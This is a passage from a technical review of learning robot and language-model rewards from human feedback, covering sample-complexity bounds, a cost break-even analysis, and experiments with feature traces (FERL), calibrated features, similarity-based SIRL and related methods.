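*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) makes this precise for rewards that rate each answer as either good or bad. In its setting, a language model drafts several answers to a request, at least some fixed share of which tend to be good, and the learner has to pick a good one. Given d requests with two answers each, there are 2^d ways to label one answer in each pair good and the other bad. If the class of possible rewards contains a match for every one of these labelings, then feedback on some of the pairs implies nothing about the others. The "alignment dimension" of the class is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a finite amount of feedback is enough if and only if this dimension is finite.

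Their theorem does not separate the reward into features and weights. But fixing the features in advance only removes rewards from the class, so it can lower the dimension but not raise it.

Correlated data and unknown nonlinear features therefore increase the amount of feedback needed much more than a long list of candidate features does. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters can usually include it without needing much more feedback, provided the learner exploits the fact that most candidates don't matter.

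### The cost of weighing known features

Zhu and colleagues give a bound for the case in which the features are already in place. Let m be the number of features, n the number of comparisons, w the true weights and ŵ the estimates that make the observed choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w) ≤ C × (m + log(1/δ)) / n

Here Σ is a table of how the features vary, alone and together, across the pairs people compared. The left side is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference over those pairs. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the number of features. Fitting a weight to all 27 candidates takes up to nine times as many comparisons as fitting three, unless the method uses the fact that most weights are zero.

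The bound assumes that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The constant C also grows steeply with the largest reward differences the model allows, because an obvious choice gives little information about how much better the winner is. Zhu and colleagues note that developers may keep training φ when they fit a language reward model, whereas the analysis holds φ fixed. The analysis therefore covers the feedback needed for the second stage of features-first learning, but not what is needed to construct the features.

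The left side also measures error only in directions along which the data vary. In the example with perfectly correlated features, the true weights are 3 and −4, and the estimates might be −1 and 0. The errors are −4 and 4, which cancel in every pair, so the left side is zero. The bound therefore holds even though a robot using these estimates prefers to carry coffee over the laptop.

This matters as soon as a system acts on the learned reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed a choice among four options in which picking the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner collects. They analyze a remedy called pessimism, which lowers the scores of options that the data cover poorly. In the same example, the loss under pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Good features reduce the number of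 comparisons needed to learn the weights, but those comparisons still have to cover the relevant options.

### Learning shared features from many rewards

Bounds that include the cost of construction come from work on learning across tasks. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied a procedure with two stages. The learner first fits one shared φ to T earlier tasks, each with its own head and n₁ examples. It then freezes φ and fits only a new head to n₂ examples of a new task. Suppose there are d raw inputs and each of the m features is a weighted sum of them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected error on the new task is at most about

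σ² × (dm / (n₁T) + m / n₂)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the examples. Learning the new task from scratch gives about σ² × d / n₂. The first term is the cost of construction, and all the earlier examples help to reduce it. The second is the cost of weighing.

With 100 raw inputs, three features, a noise variance of one and a target error of 0.1, learning each task from scratch takes about 1,000 examples. If the learner has already seen six tasks with 1,000 examples each, the first term is 300/6,000, or 0.05. The seventh task then needs only 60 examples to bring the second term to 0.05 as well and meet the target. The true constants could change these numbers a lot, but the saving depends mainly on the ratio of raw inputs (d) to features (m).

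The main assumption is that the earlier tasks are diverse. Their weights have to cover all m directions about evenly, and Du and colleagues require at least twice as many tasks as features. If everyone in a household weighs laptop distance and tilt in the ratio 3 to −4, the learner needs only one combined feature, 3 × distance − 4 × tilt, to fit all their feedback. No head on this feature can express the reward of a guest who cares about laptop distance but not tilt, even if the learner gets many more examples from the same household.

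The other conditions are demanding too:

- An exact shared representation exists, and every task's reward is a weighted sum of its features.
- The situations in the earlier tasks cover those in the new one.
- Each earlier task has many more examples than there are raw inputs, so a large number of tiny tasks is not enough.
- Examples come with noisy numerical scores, and the learner minimizes squared error. People's choices between two options do not fit this directly.

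For nonlinear features, Du and colleagues replace dm with a measure of how complex the possible representations are, and require all tasks to draw their situations from the same distribution. They also explain why the result relies so heavily on task diversity. If the tasks are merely random draws from some population, then in some cases more data per task cannot reduce the error below a level set by the number of tasks.

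Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, allow nonlinear heads and a wide range of losses, including logistic regression, the kind of model that Bradley–Terry fitting uses. Up to logarithms, their bound on the error is

(1/ν) × √((C_φ + T × C_head) / (n₁T)) + √(C_head / n₂)

C_φ and C_head measure the complexity of the possible representations and heads, and ν measures how well the earlier tasks cover the features. Halving ν doubles the first term, and offsetting this takes four times as much earlier data. The result also assumes that the true features and heads are among those the learner considers, and that all tasks share the same distribution of situations. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) adds lower bounds for linear features, so constructing them requires some minimum amount of data.

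These results partly support features-first learning, because a reward head on good frozen features needs little data. But people don't answer questions about features in either procedure. The first stage fits φ and all the heads together from feedback on the tasks, which is joint learning with several heads. The bounds show that reusing features reduces the feedback needed, but whether people should teach those features directly depends on how much effort the teaching takes.

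### The break-even point

Let N_F be the number of questions about features, c_F the time each one takes, and c_R the time for one answer about the reward. Let N_joint be the number of reward answers needed to learn one reward from scratch, and N_head the number needed once φ is in place. If K rewards use the same features and a joint learner starts afresh each time, features-first learning takes less of people's time when

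c_F × N_F < K × c_R × (N_joint − N_head)

The left side is the time spent teaching features, and the right side is the time this teaching saves. Learning features first therefore saves time overall when feature questions are quick, when few are needed, or when many rewards share the features.

But a joint learner can also reuse what it has learned. If its φ is good enough after K₀ sufficiently diverse rewards, it also needs only N_head answers for each later reward. The saving then stops growing, and min(K, K₀) replaces K in the inequality.

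This rough illustration uses the 1,000 and 60 answers from the example above. It assumes that each answer takes four seconds, that teaching the features takes two hours, and that a joint learner can reuse its features after six rewards.

| Rewards to learn | Joint learning | Features-first learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 minutes | 124 minutes |
| 2 | 133 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 6 | 400 minutes | 144 minutes |
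| 20 | 456 minutes | 200 minutes |

Features-first learning takes less total time than joint learning from the second reward onward. It can save at most 376 minutes on reward answers, so if teaching the features took eight hours, it would always take longer overall. If the first six rewards were too alike for joint learning to find all the features, K₀ would be larger and the maximum saving would rise.

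The answer then depends on N_F, which in turn depends on how much a person can convey in one lesson. In a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, which puts every state along the way in order. A single trace therefore supplies many comparisons, as Bobu and colleagues point out. A trace with 20 recorded states gives 190, although they overlap heavily. An ordering of 20 items contains at most about 61 bits, and the real amount is smaller because neighboring states resemble each other. One trace can still convey far more than a single choice between two paths, which supplies at most one bit.

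The calculation assumes that both strategies learn equally good rewards. If the person forgets to teach a feature, N_head is undefined, because a head on frozen features can't express the part of the reward that depends on it, no matter how many answers the person gives.

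## Teaching a robot one named feature at a time

Features-first learning becomes worthwhile sooner when each feature takes less effort to teach. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), designed the feature trace to reduce that effort. In their method, a robot starts with a few features, and a person pushes it because it ignores something they care about. The robot stops and collects several traces of the missing feature. It trains a small network on them, adds the result to φ, and goes back to the original push to set the new feature's weight. In 2022 Bobu and colleagues extended the method to robots that start with no features. A person teaches every feature in turn, then gives a few demonstrations of the task.

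### From a trace to a feature

To teach the robot about the laptop, a person places the robot's arm directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions. The resulting feature measures nearness to the laptop. It is highest directly above the laptop and falls to zero at the comfortable distance, so someone who wants to protect the laptop gives the feature a negative weight.

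Nobody has to put a number on any position. People score such things unreliably, and a network would need a very large set of scores. A trace supplies only an order, in which every state should have at least as high a feature value as the states after it. A trace of n states therefore gives

n(n − 1) / 2

ordered pairs. Five states give 10 pairs. The traces in the 2022 experiments averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 pairs, so ten of them give 4,650.

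Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each pair of states, with feature values in place of rewards. This gives P(s above s′), the probability that state s has a higher feature value than state s′. Training maximizes this probability when s comes earlier in a trace than s′. The formula allows for some pairs in the wrong order, so the robot can still learn from a trace made with an unsteady hand.

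Order within each trace still leaves the scale open. One trace could fall from 10 to 8 and another from 3 to 1, and both would satisfy all their comparisons even though both began above the laptop. FERL therefore assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. It matches starts with starts and ends with ends, and trains the network to find both members of a matched pair equally likely to be higher. The full loss is

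L = − Σ_ordered log P(s above s′) − λ Σ_matched [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

The bracketed term is largest when the two values are equal. Ten traces yield only 90 matched pairs but thousands of ordered ones, so Bobu and colleagues included each matched pair five times and set λ to 10. When a feature has no natural path from its maximum to its minimum, a person can start or stop the trace partway and give the feature's value there as a percentage of its full range, such as 80 percent at the start.

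After training, FERL rescales the feature so that its weight is comparable with the others. If a push started the lesson, the robot computes how that push would have bent the rest of its path, then compares the feature totals of the bent and original paths. If the bent path has a lower total for nearness to the laptop, the weight on nearness becomes more negative. If the person is teaching everything from scratch, the robot fits all the weights to demonstrations, using the loop described earlier that matches feature totals. When a lesson starts with a push, the robot must also detect that its existing features cannot explain the push. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a related framework for detecting features that demonstrations leave underspecified.

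### How good the taught features were

Bobu and colleagues first had someone who knew the algorithm teach six features to a real arm with seven joints:

- height above the table
- tilt of a coffee cup
- nearness to a laptop, within 30 centimeters
- nearness to a laptop in a place where it never stood during training
- nearness to a person, with a wider zone in front of them than at their sides
- being above either of two objects or, less seriously, passing between them

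The researchers recorded 20 traces for each feature, except the moved laptop and the pair of objects, which got 40 each, and trained networks on random subsets of the traces. To test a network, they drew 10,000 states evenly from everything the arm could reach, including many far from any trace, and compared the network's output with the formula the teacher had in mind.

The errors were much smaller than an untrained network's and generally fell with more traces. Four traces were enough for the table and the laptop. With ten traces, most of the features closely resembled their formulas, but the network for the two objects learned only the rough shape of the zone to avoid.

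The input was part of the trouble with that last feature. The network received 27 numbers, the coordinates of the arm's joints and of the objects, and most of them are irrelevant to the feature. When Bobu and colleagues cut the input to nine numbers, the positions of the hand and the two objects, the network recovered the finer shape as well. But an engineer who chooses those nine numbers has already done some of the work that learning was supposed to do.

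The same problem affected every feature in a less visible way. The full description of a state had 36 numbers, including nine for the hand's orientation. The arm's joints move together, and the hand turns as it travels, so a network could fit the traces using the wrong inputs. Bobu and colleagues found it "surprisingly difficult" to train on positions and orientations together, so for their main results they gave each network only positions or only orientations, whichever suited the feature. Training on all 36 numbers gave larger errors for every feature, and much larger ones for nearness to a person and for the moved laptop.

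They also tried to automate the choice of input. Their procedure briefly trained one network on positions and another on orientations using half of the traces, tested both on the other half, and kept the kind of input that did better. It picked correctly about 85 percent of the time, and a wrong pick made the learned feature worse than no selection. Spurious correlations are the main objection to joint learning, but they also occurred here, where the robot was learning single features from far fewer inputs than a camera image has.

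### One missing feature

Good features matter only if they lead to better rewards. In the first comparison, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The true reward ignored one known feature, cup tilt, and gave equal weight to the other known feature and the missing one. The missing feature was nearness to the laptop in one task, height above the table in another, and nearness to a person in the third.

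Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep IRL network of the kind that Wulfmeier and Finn developed. The network learned from demonstrations and was also given the known features. They chose some demonstrations to focus on the missing feature, some on the known one, and some on the trade-off between them. The network received up to ten demonstrations, while FERL received up to ten traces and a push. A demonstration averaged 61 states and a trace 31 (the 2021 paper gives 39), so the network always had more data points.

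FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the deep network's at every amount of data. FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while the deep network's error showed no such trend and varied widely depending on which demonstrations it received. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that many more demonstrations might have fixed this.

The test may have favored traces, because its 10,000 states covered the whole reach of the arm. Traces were chosen to include bad states. Demonstrations follow good paths, so they give little information about bad states, although some started above the laptop. Even a large error in the learned reward can be harmless if it is in a place that a sensible path never enters, so a second test carries more weight. The robot planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal under each learned reward, and Bobu and colleagues scored the paths with the true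 reward. FERL's paths were significantly better in this test too.

The number of recorded states is also a poor measure of human effort. Neither paper compares how long the traces and demonstrations took, so the experiments establish an advantage per recorded state but not necessarily per minute.

### Every feature from scratch

In the 2022 paper, the robot no longer started with any known features, and the true reward depended equally on one, two or three features. The state counts below are based on the average lengths of a demonstration (64) and a trace (31).

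| What the true reward depends on | Data for FERL | Data for deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration (about 370 states) | 10 demonstrations (640 states) |
| Height and the laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations (about 750 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) |
| Height, the laptop and a person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 states) | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) |

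When only height mattered, deep IRL learned a good reward with enough data, and its paths were as good as FERL's. Height is one of the 27 inputs with a constant subtracted, so the network had almost no feature to construct. Path quality did not differ significantly between the methods over all three tasks, but FERL's paths were significantly better when the two harder tasks were analysed alone. In those two tasks, the deep network learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but got the trade-off between the features wrong.

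FERL's advantage depends on having the right features, not just on modeling the reward as a weighted sum, which was the form of the true reward. When Bobu and colleagues tested weighted sums of up to ten randomly generated features, these did consistently worse than the deep network.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that traces help partly because they order the states along the way, while a demonstration shows only that the whole path was good.

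### When novices teach

Twelve people who did not know the method then tried to teach the robot. All had technical backgrounds and were aged 18 to 30, and eleven were men. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one. After watching an instruction video and practicing on one feature, each participant gave ten traces each for the table, the laptop and nearness to a person.

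The features the novices taught were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant, but with only twelve people, that is weak evidence that there is no difference. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give, but the mouse made it hard to give them. Those who taught all three features better than average were more confident than the rest before they saw any results, so people may have some sense of whether their teaching has worked.

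Bobu and colleagues repeated the reward comparisons with the novices' features. The deep network still learned from the same expert demonstrations on the real arm. FERL combined the novices' features using pushes or demonstrations from experts, so the novices never taught a whole reward.

FERL still learned clearly better rewards than deep IRL when one feature was missing, but it had no reliable advantage when novices had taught all three. With one feature missing, the known features were exact and errors could enter through only one term of the sum, whereas every term was noisy when all three were taught. The mouse and the unequal quality of the data may explain part of the result, as Bobu and colleagues argue, but they had no real-arm study with novices to test this.

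The participants also knew what to teach, because the experimenters named each feature and showed them a picture of it. A person at home has to work out for themselves that the robot's distance from the laptop is what bothers them. Even then, some concerns are hard to trace. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which a person may recognize without knowing how to move the arm from more comfort to less, and strict limits, where the value jumps instead of falling gradually.

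### When a feature matters only sometimes

A robot can learn a feature correctly and still give it the wrong weight in some situations. Nearness to the laptop is the same whether the robot carries a full mug or an empty one, but few people would want it to detour around the laptop with an empty mug. A robot with a fixed weight on nearness protects the laptop in both cases or in neither. It could learn a separate reward for each situation, but then the person has to give feedback again for every new one, such as a half-full mug or a hotter stove.

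Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weights fixed and reshape the features. Their method takes an existing feature φᵢ, which they call a base feature, and trains a small network to turn it into a calibrated feature φ′ᵢ that also depends on the rest of the situation:

r(s) = w₁ × φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + … + w_M × φ′_M(φ_M(s), s)

Suppose a person gives laptop distance a weight of 3. With a full mug, the calibrated feature might be 0.1 above the laptop and 0.9 far from it, so the reward is 2.4 higher at the safer position. With an empty mug, the feature would be 1 in both places, so the reward would be the same. The weight of 3, which represents the person's concern for the laptop, doesn't change between the two cases.

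The network trains on answers to the feature questions described earlier, in which a person picks the situation that better respects one named feature or says the two are equal. The "equal" answers teach the network that distance stops mattering when the mug is empty, and they get ten times the usual weight in the loss. Because the network takes the whole state as input, it has to learn from the data that fullness affects how much laptop distance matters and that the stove does not. An engineer, a set of traces or a language model could supply the base features, but the person answering questions about a feature has to understand what it means.

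### The comparison with joint learning

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared calibrated features with joint learning in three simulated kitchens. The robot carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness, or a utensil of varying sharpness past a stove of varying heat. Each kitchen had three features. Each state had 23 numbers describing the hand's position and orientation, the positions of three objects, and the two varying properties.

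The competing method was a shared network with either a single reward head or 10, 25 or 50 heads, each trained on a different simulated preference. After pretraining, every method learned ten new rewards from choices between states. The score was the share of new choices that the learned reward predicted correctly. Context changed the meaning of one of the three features in one set of tests and of all three in another.

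The table shows accuracy after five choices about each new reward. Each row for one feature averages the results for the three features in that kitchen, and the last column shows the best joint learner in each test.

| Kitchen | Features that context affects | Calibrated features | Best joint learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | One | 80.0% | 66.0% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | One | 77.5% | 66.8% |
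| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Utensil | One | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% |

The headline figure of "up to 15%" is a difference in percentage points. It comes from the block task when only stove distance depended on heat, where accuracy after five choices was 80.2 percent against 65.3 percent. With ten choices, the gaps ranged from 5 to 15 points when context affected one feature and from 5 to 10 points when it affected all three.

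The gap is narrower in the harder tests mostly because the joint learners did better. Both methods had 100 pretraining questions in the tests with one affected feature and 300 in the tests with three. With 100 questions, a joint learner with 50 heads gets only two per head, which is too few to learn much. The method that calibrates features started with the one affected feature already identified, so it used all 100 questions on that feature and took the other two as given. With 300 questions, it still had 100 per feature, while the joint learner had three times as many as before for its one shared representation.

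### What the baselines received, and which questions count

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues do not say whether the joint learners received the base features as inputs. The calibrated features start from formulas an engineer wrote for stove distance, cup angle and the rest. A network that starts from the 23 raw numbers has to construct those formulas before it can learn how heat or fullness changes them. If the joint learners started from the raw numbers, some of the calibrated features' advantage comes from the engineer's formulas rather than from asking about features. Testing a joint learner with the same base features and the same number of questions would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

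Other choices helped the joint learners, which could use more flexible reward heads and keep adjusting their features while learning the new reward. In the method's favor, the simulated people's true rewards were exact weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes.

The paper's largest claim is that a learner with calibrated features needs a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy. This figure counts only the questions about each new reward. Suppose a learner with calibrated features needs 10 answers per reward, a joint learner needs 100, and both have already used 100 for pretraining. The totals are 110 and 200 for one reward, and 200 and 1,100 for ten, so even with ten rewards the full saving is closer to fivefold. The claim fits the break-even calculation above, in which good features help more as more rewards use them.

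Calibrated features are also easier to reuse, which these totals don't reflect. All the tests in a kitchen used the same three networks, whether context affected one feature or all of them. The joint learners needed new pretraining for each version, because their representation encoded the particular mixture of features in the training rewards.

The learned features failed most visibly in the case that motivated them, when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The networks' outputs still depended somewhat on distance. In the simulation, distance from the stove becomes irrelevant only at a heat of exactly zero, and the cup feature has a similar jump at zero fullness. The training states' heats and fill levels were drawn at random from a continuous range, so they would almost never include an exact zero. A few deliberate questions about a cold stove and an empty cup might fix this, but more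 random questions would not.

### Twelve people and their kitchens

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also tested feature questions on 12 people, aged 22 to 65, in laboratory sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. After 50 practice questions, each person answered 100 about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a human, and 100 about how heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. The researchers estimated in their instructions that each set of 100 would take eight to ten minutes, or five to six seconds an answer. Sharpness and heat each had only a few fixed levels, so the questions included a cold stove, and the failure from the simulation did not recur.

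Participants then inspected four unlabeled versions of each feature: the base feature and networks trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated how well each matched what they wanted, on a scale from 4 to 28, and ranked the four.

| Answers used in training | Average rating | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
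| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

All the trained versions got significantly higher ratings than the base feature, and 50 answers were significantly better than 25. Going from 50 to 100 answers added little, and for the stove both versions scored 22.6. So a person can adjust one feature to their own taste in about five minutes, at least when they have already been told which feature and which part of the context to think about. The study did not learn a reward from the calibrated features or compare them with a joint learner, so the evidence for the large saving in reward questions comes from simulated people.

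Before the questions began, the participants wrote down what they wanted. For the utensils, six of the 12 gave a version of the same rule, such as "The sharper the utensil the further away." The other six described five different variants. One wanted a zone around the person that no utensil ever enters, with a larger zone for sharper ones. Another did not care where a spoon or spatula went, and stopped caring about the knife once it was far enough away. For the stove, seven people shared a general rule and five had their own. One of those five wanted the same circle of clear space for every utensil, and another made an exception for spatulas.

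Nearly everyone agreed on the direction but differed on thresholds, exceptions and the shape of the zone, so the named feature "far enough from the knife" was a different function for different people. A single reviewer sorted the answers and put all the vague ones together, so there may be more disagreement within the groups.

This affects how much time features-first learning takes. A household can share one lesson about how to measure distance from a stove, but if each member means something different by a safe distance, each has to answer the calibration questions, and those answers help only with that person's own tasks. At 100 answers per feature, three features take about half an hour per person, or half that if 50 answers are enough. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest starting everyone from the common pattern and personalizing from there, which could cut the time further, but they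 have not tested this.

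## Aligning a whole feature space with human judgments

Some features, such as comfort, are hard to teach with a trace, but people may still be able to say which movements seem alike. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learns from such judgments. A person watches three robot movements and picks the two most similar. Nobody has to name a feature, and the answers train all of φ at once.

### From three paths to a feature space

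Bobu and colleagues show three paths because people find it easier to compare similarities than to decide whether two paths are similar enough to count as "similar". The network turns each path into a short list of numbers, its features. The distance d between two paths is the sum of the squared differences between their features. If the person pairs P₁ with P₂ and leaves out N, the loss for that answer is

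max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

This is a triplet loss with a small margin, α, that the designer chooses. The loss reaches zero once the two similar paths are at least α closer to each other than either is to N.

Suppose paths A and B both carry the mug low and swing wide of the laptop, A to the left and B to the right, while path C starts like A but passes over the laptop. A person who cares about spills picks A and B as the most similar pair. An untrained network with two features might give A the values (0.2, 0.8), B (0.6, 0.5) and C (0.3, 0.6), which puts A closest to C. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is (0.25 − 0.05 + 0.1) + (0.25 − 0.10 + 0.1), or 0.55. Training pulls A and B together and pushes C away, perhaps moving A to (0.3, 0.8), B to (0.4, 0.7) and C to (0.3, 0.2).

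| | A to B | A to C | B to C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| After training | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0 |

The network can't satisfy many such answers by measuring left and right, because people keep pairing paths that differ in that respect.

Distances don't determine what each number means, though. Rotating the whole feature space leaves every distance unchanged, so one learned feature may blend height and distance from the laptop. A linear reward head can undo the blend, but people can't point to the number that measures distance from the laptop, whereas they could if that feature had been taught with traces.

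Once φ is learned, each person compares pairs of paths in the usual way, and the learner fits a separate reward head to that person's comparisons.

### A thousand simulated answers

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in two environments.

| | Grid | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| States in a path | 9 | 21 |
| Numbers describing a path | 19 | 2,037 |
| Features behind the true rewards | Distances from a laptop and two obstacles, tilt | Height above the table, tilt, distance from a laptop, distance from a person |

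The simulated people answered similarity questions by computing the four true features of each path and picking the closest pair. The learner saw only the raw numbers. Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with four other ways of preparing φ:

- comparisons from a single person who weighs all four features equally
- comparisons from 10 or 50 people with different preferences, using the kind of multi-task joint learning described earlier
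- reconstruction, in which a network compresses each path and then rebuilds it, with no human input
- random features, from a network that has had no training at all

SIRL and the methods that used comparisons got the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. The first test measured how well a weighted sum of the learned features predicted the four true features. The second used each φ to learn 20 new rewards, each from 10 to 190 comparisons, then checked how many further comparisons each learned reward predicted correctly.

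With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did best on both tests in both environments. In the grid, 100 answers supported reward learning about as well. In the arm environment, 100 were far too few, and rewards learned from SIRL's features were no better than those learned from random features. Training on reconstruction first only brought SIRL up to the level of reconstruction alone. With more answers, SIRL outperformed reconstruction, but it then did better without the reconstruction step. Bobu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing 2,037 correlated numbers is a poor starting point because a network can get very good at it without singling out anything a person cares about.

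The most surprising result was that random features often beat features pretrained on people's preferences. In the grid, features trained on 50 people's comparisons even predicted the true features worse than random ones did. A network pretrained on preferences may be biased toward patterns that happened to predict earlier choices, which a new reward head would then have to overcome. An untrained network blends its inputs arbitrarily but doesn't have this bias.

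Bobu and colleagues let every method except SIRL keep adjusting its features while learning a new reward, because those methods worked better that way. The network with "random features" was therefore an ordinary joint learner starting from scratch in the reward test. A network pretrained on other people's preferences did worse than this one, which had no pretraining.

The amount of data probably explains much of this. With 1,000 comparisons spread over 50 people, there are only 20 per person, while a path in the arm environment has 2,037 inputs. The theoretical guarantees for shared features require the number of examples per task to be much larger than the number of inputs. By contrast, pretraining on 15 million votes did help the reward models of Wang and colleagues. The random-features result is therefore a reason for caution with small preference datasets, but it shouldn't be extended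 to large ones.

The comparison also favored SIRL in some ways. A similarity answer picks one of three possible pairs, so it can supply up to 1.58 bits of information, while a choice between two paths supplies at most one. Answering a similarity question also requires a person to watch three paths instead of two. The simulated people made no mistakes and considered all four features in every similarity answer, whereas real people might overlook one.

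### Ten people and one baseline

Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with technical backgrounds, then answered questions about the simulated arm. Bobu and colleagues reduced the task to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and explained both beforehand. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions, and all 1,000 answers trained one shared φ. Each participant then received a scenario that implied a preference, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it important for the arm to stay high above the table, and compared 100 pairs of paths based on that preference. The learner fit a reward to 70 of these comparisons and used the other 30 to test it.

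SIRL's features were about twice as good as random ones at predicting the true features. The rewards learned from them also predicted people's choices significantly better (p = 0.025), but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the interface, which showed a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen. Some participants noticed that two paths could look similar from one angle and different from another.

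When the researchers trained the features without one participant's similarity answers, they could still learn that person's reward almost as well. So a group could share the work of answering similarity questions, at least if its members notice the same things. The participants in this study had all just heard the same description of what to notice.

Random features were the only baseline in the study. Bobu and colleagues chose them because they had been the best realistic alternative in simulation. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions on top of the 70 comparisons used for training. For someone planning to collect feedback, the most important comparison would be with a joint learner given 170 comparisons per person. The study did not test such a learner, which might have performed just as well.

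### Are similarity judgments free of preferences?

SIRL's main argument is that similarity questions are "preference-agnostic". Two people who want opposite things should give the same answers, so one φ can serve both. This is at least partly right, because similarity answers don't depend on which direction a person prefers. Someone who wants the mug far from the laptop and someone who wants it close would agree that a path over the laptop differs from one that avoids it.

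Similarity judgments depend on how much each feature matters to the person. Suppose path A has a height of 0.2 and a laptop distance of 0.8. Path B differs from A only in having a laptop distance of 0.3, and path C differs from A only in having a height of 0.6. If both features count equally, A is closer to C, because 0.4² is less than 0.5². If differences in laptop distance count half as much, A is closer to B, because 0.25² is less than 0.4². A person's judgment of which path is more similar to A therefore gives some information about their weights, but not about the signs of those weights.

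Some of the study's participants had this problem and said they struggled to trade the two features off against each other. Bobu and colleagues conclude that similarity questions may not be entirely free of preferences. They acknowledge that comparisons get harder in the same way when several features change at once. They also say that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representations by explaining the features and scenarios, and that a study in people's own homes would therefore be a better test.

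A reward head can correct for a feature that has too little influence on φ, as long as φ retains some information about it. But if people never consider a feature when judging similarity, nothing in the training objective makes φ retain it.

Similarity also changes with context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) studied how people pick the odd one out of three photographs when a fourth provides context. One set showed a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog, since the other two are vehicles. When the context was a deer, people picked the canoe, because the other two pictures both contain animals. Born and colleagues let the context photograph change how much each direction in the feature space counted, which improved predictions of human choices by up to 15 percent over a model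 without context.

The tests used photographs, not robot movements, but whether a mug is full or empty could easily change which paths seem alike. People answering similarity questions would then need to be told what is in the mug.

### Other sources of similarity

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, wanted to avoid telling people what to prefer. They asked 25 people to choose the videos, sounds and head movements that a small robot for finding lost items would use to signal, for example, that it was searching. Participants browsed up to 100 options at a time and tried out the ones that interested them. The researchers then applied SIRL's triplet loss to this behavior. Each triplet contained two options that a person had tried and one they had ignored, or the reverse, and the two from the same group counted as similar.

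This takes no extra effort from the user, because the data come from a task they were doing anyway. Participants tried an average of 73 options each, at about nine seconds per option. But the data are cruder than answers to similarity questions. A person may ignore one sound because it is harsh and another because it is dull, and training with this loss still moves the two closer together. What people try also depends heavily on their tastes, so it is even harder to argue that this method is free of preferences.

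To test the features, Dennler and colleagues had 42 other people rank behaviors. Features trained on both exploration and reconstruction best predicted how people ranked videos and sounds. For head movements, random features tied for best, so the result from SIRL's simulations also appeared with real people's preferences.

In a second test, with linear reward heads and feature spaces of five different sizes, some version trained on exploration performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Exploration without reconstruction performed best in only one, so the two kinds of training seem to complement each other. But reconstruction has a weakness with gestures. Dennler and colleagues point out that fear and excitement can involve very similar head positions, so a network that learns to rebuild positions places them close together, even though people read them as opposites. The study did not include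 similarity questions or pretraining on preferences, so its results don't show how exploration compares with either.

A model that learns to imitate a few human judgments can also supply many more. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted a linear transformation of a large vision model's features to people's choices of the odd one out. The resulting model matched human choices 61.7 percent of the time, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7 percent. They used it to label a much larger set of images, then trained other vision models on those labels. One of these models had placed lizards near plants with a similar texture or background, but after the training it placed them near other animals.

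The realigned models classified images better from a single labeled example per category in 32 of 40 cases. That task resembles fitting a reward head to very little feedback, but these experiments didn't involve learning a reward. Closer alignment with people also doesn't always help. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) cites earlier work in which models that scored low on alignment classified images better.

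### Tuning a vision model with rankings

SIRL's robot had access to the positions of its joints and nearby objects. A robot that relies on a camera has to extract the relevant information from images. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a vision model pretrained on photographs and adjusts its features with human feedback, using a method called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL).

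The person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. RAPL treats this as a statement about similarity, in which the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst is:

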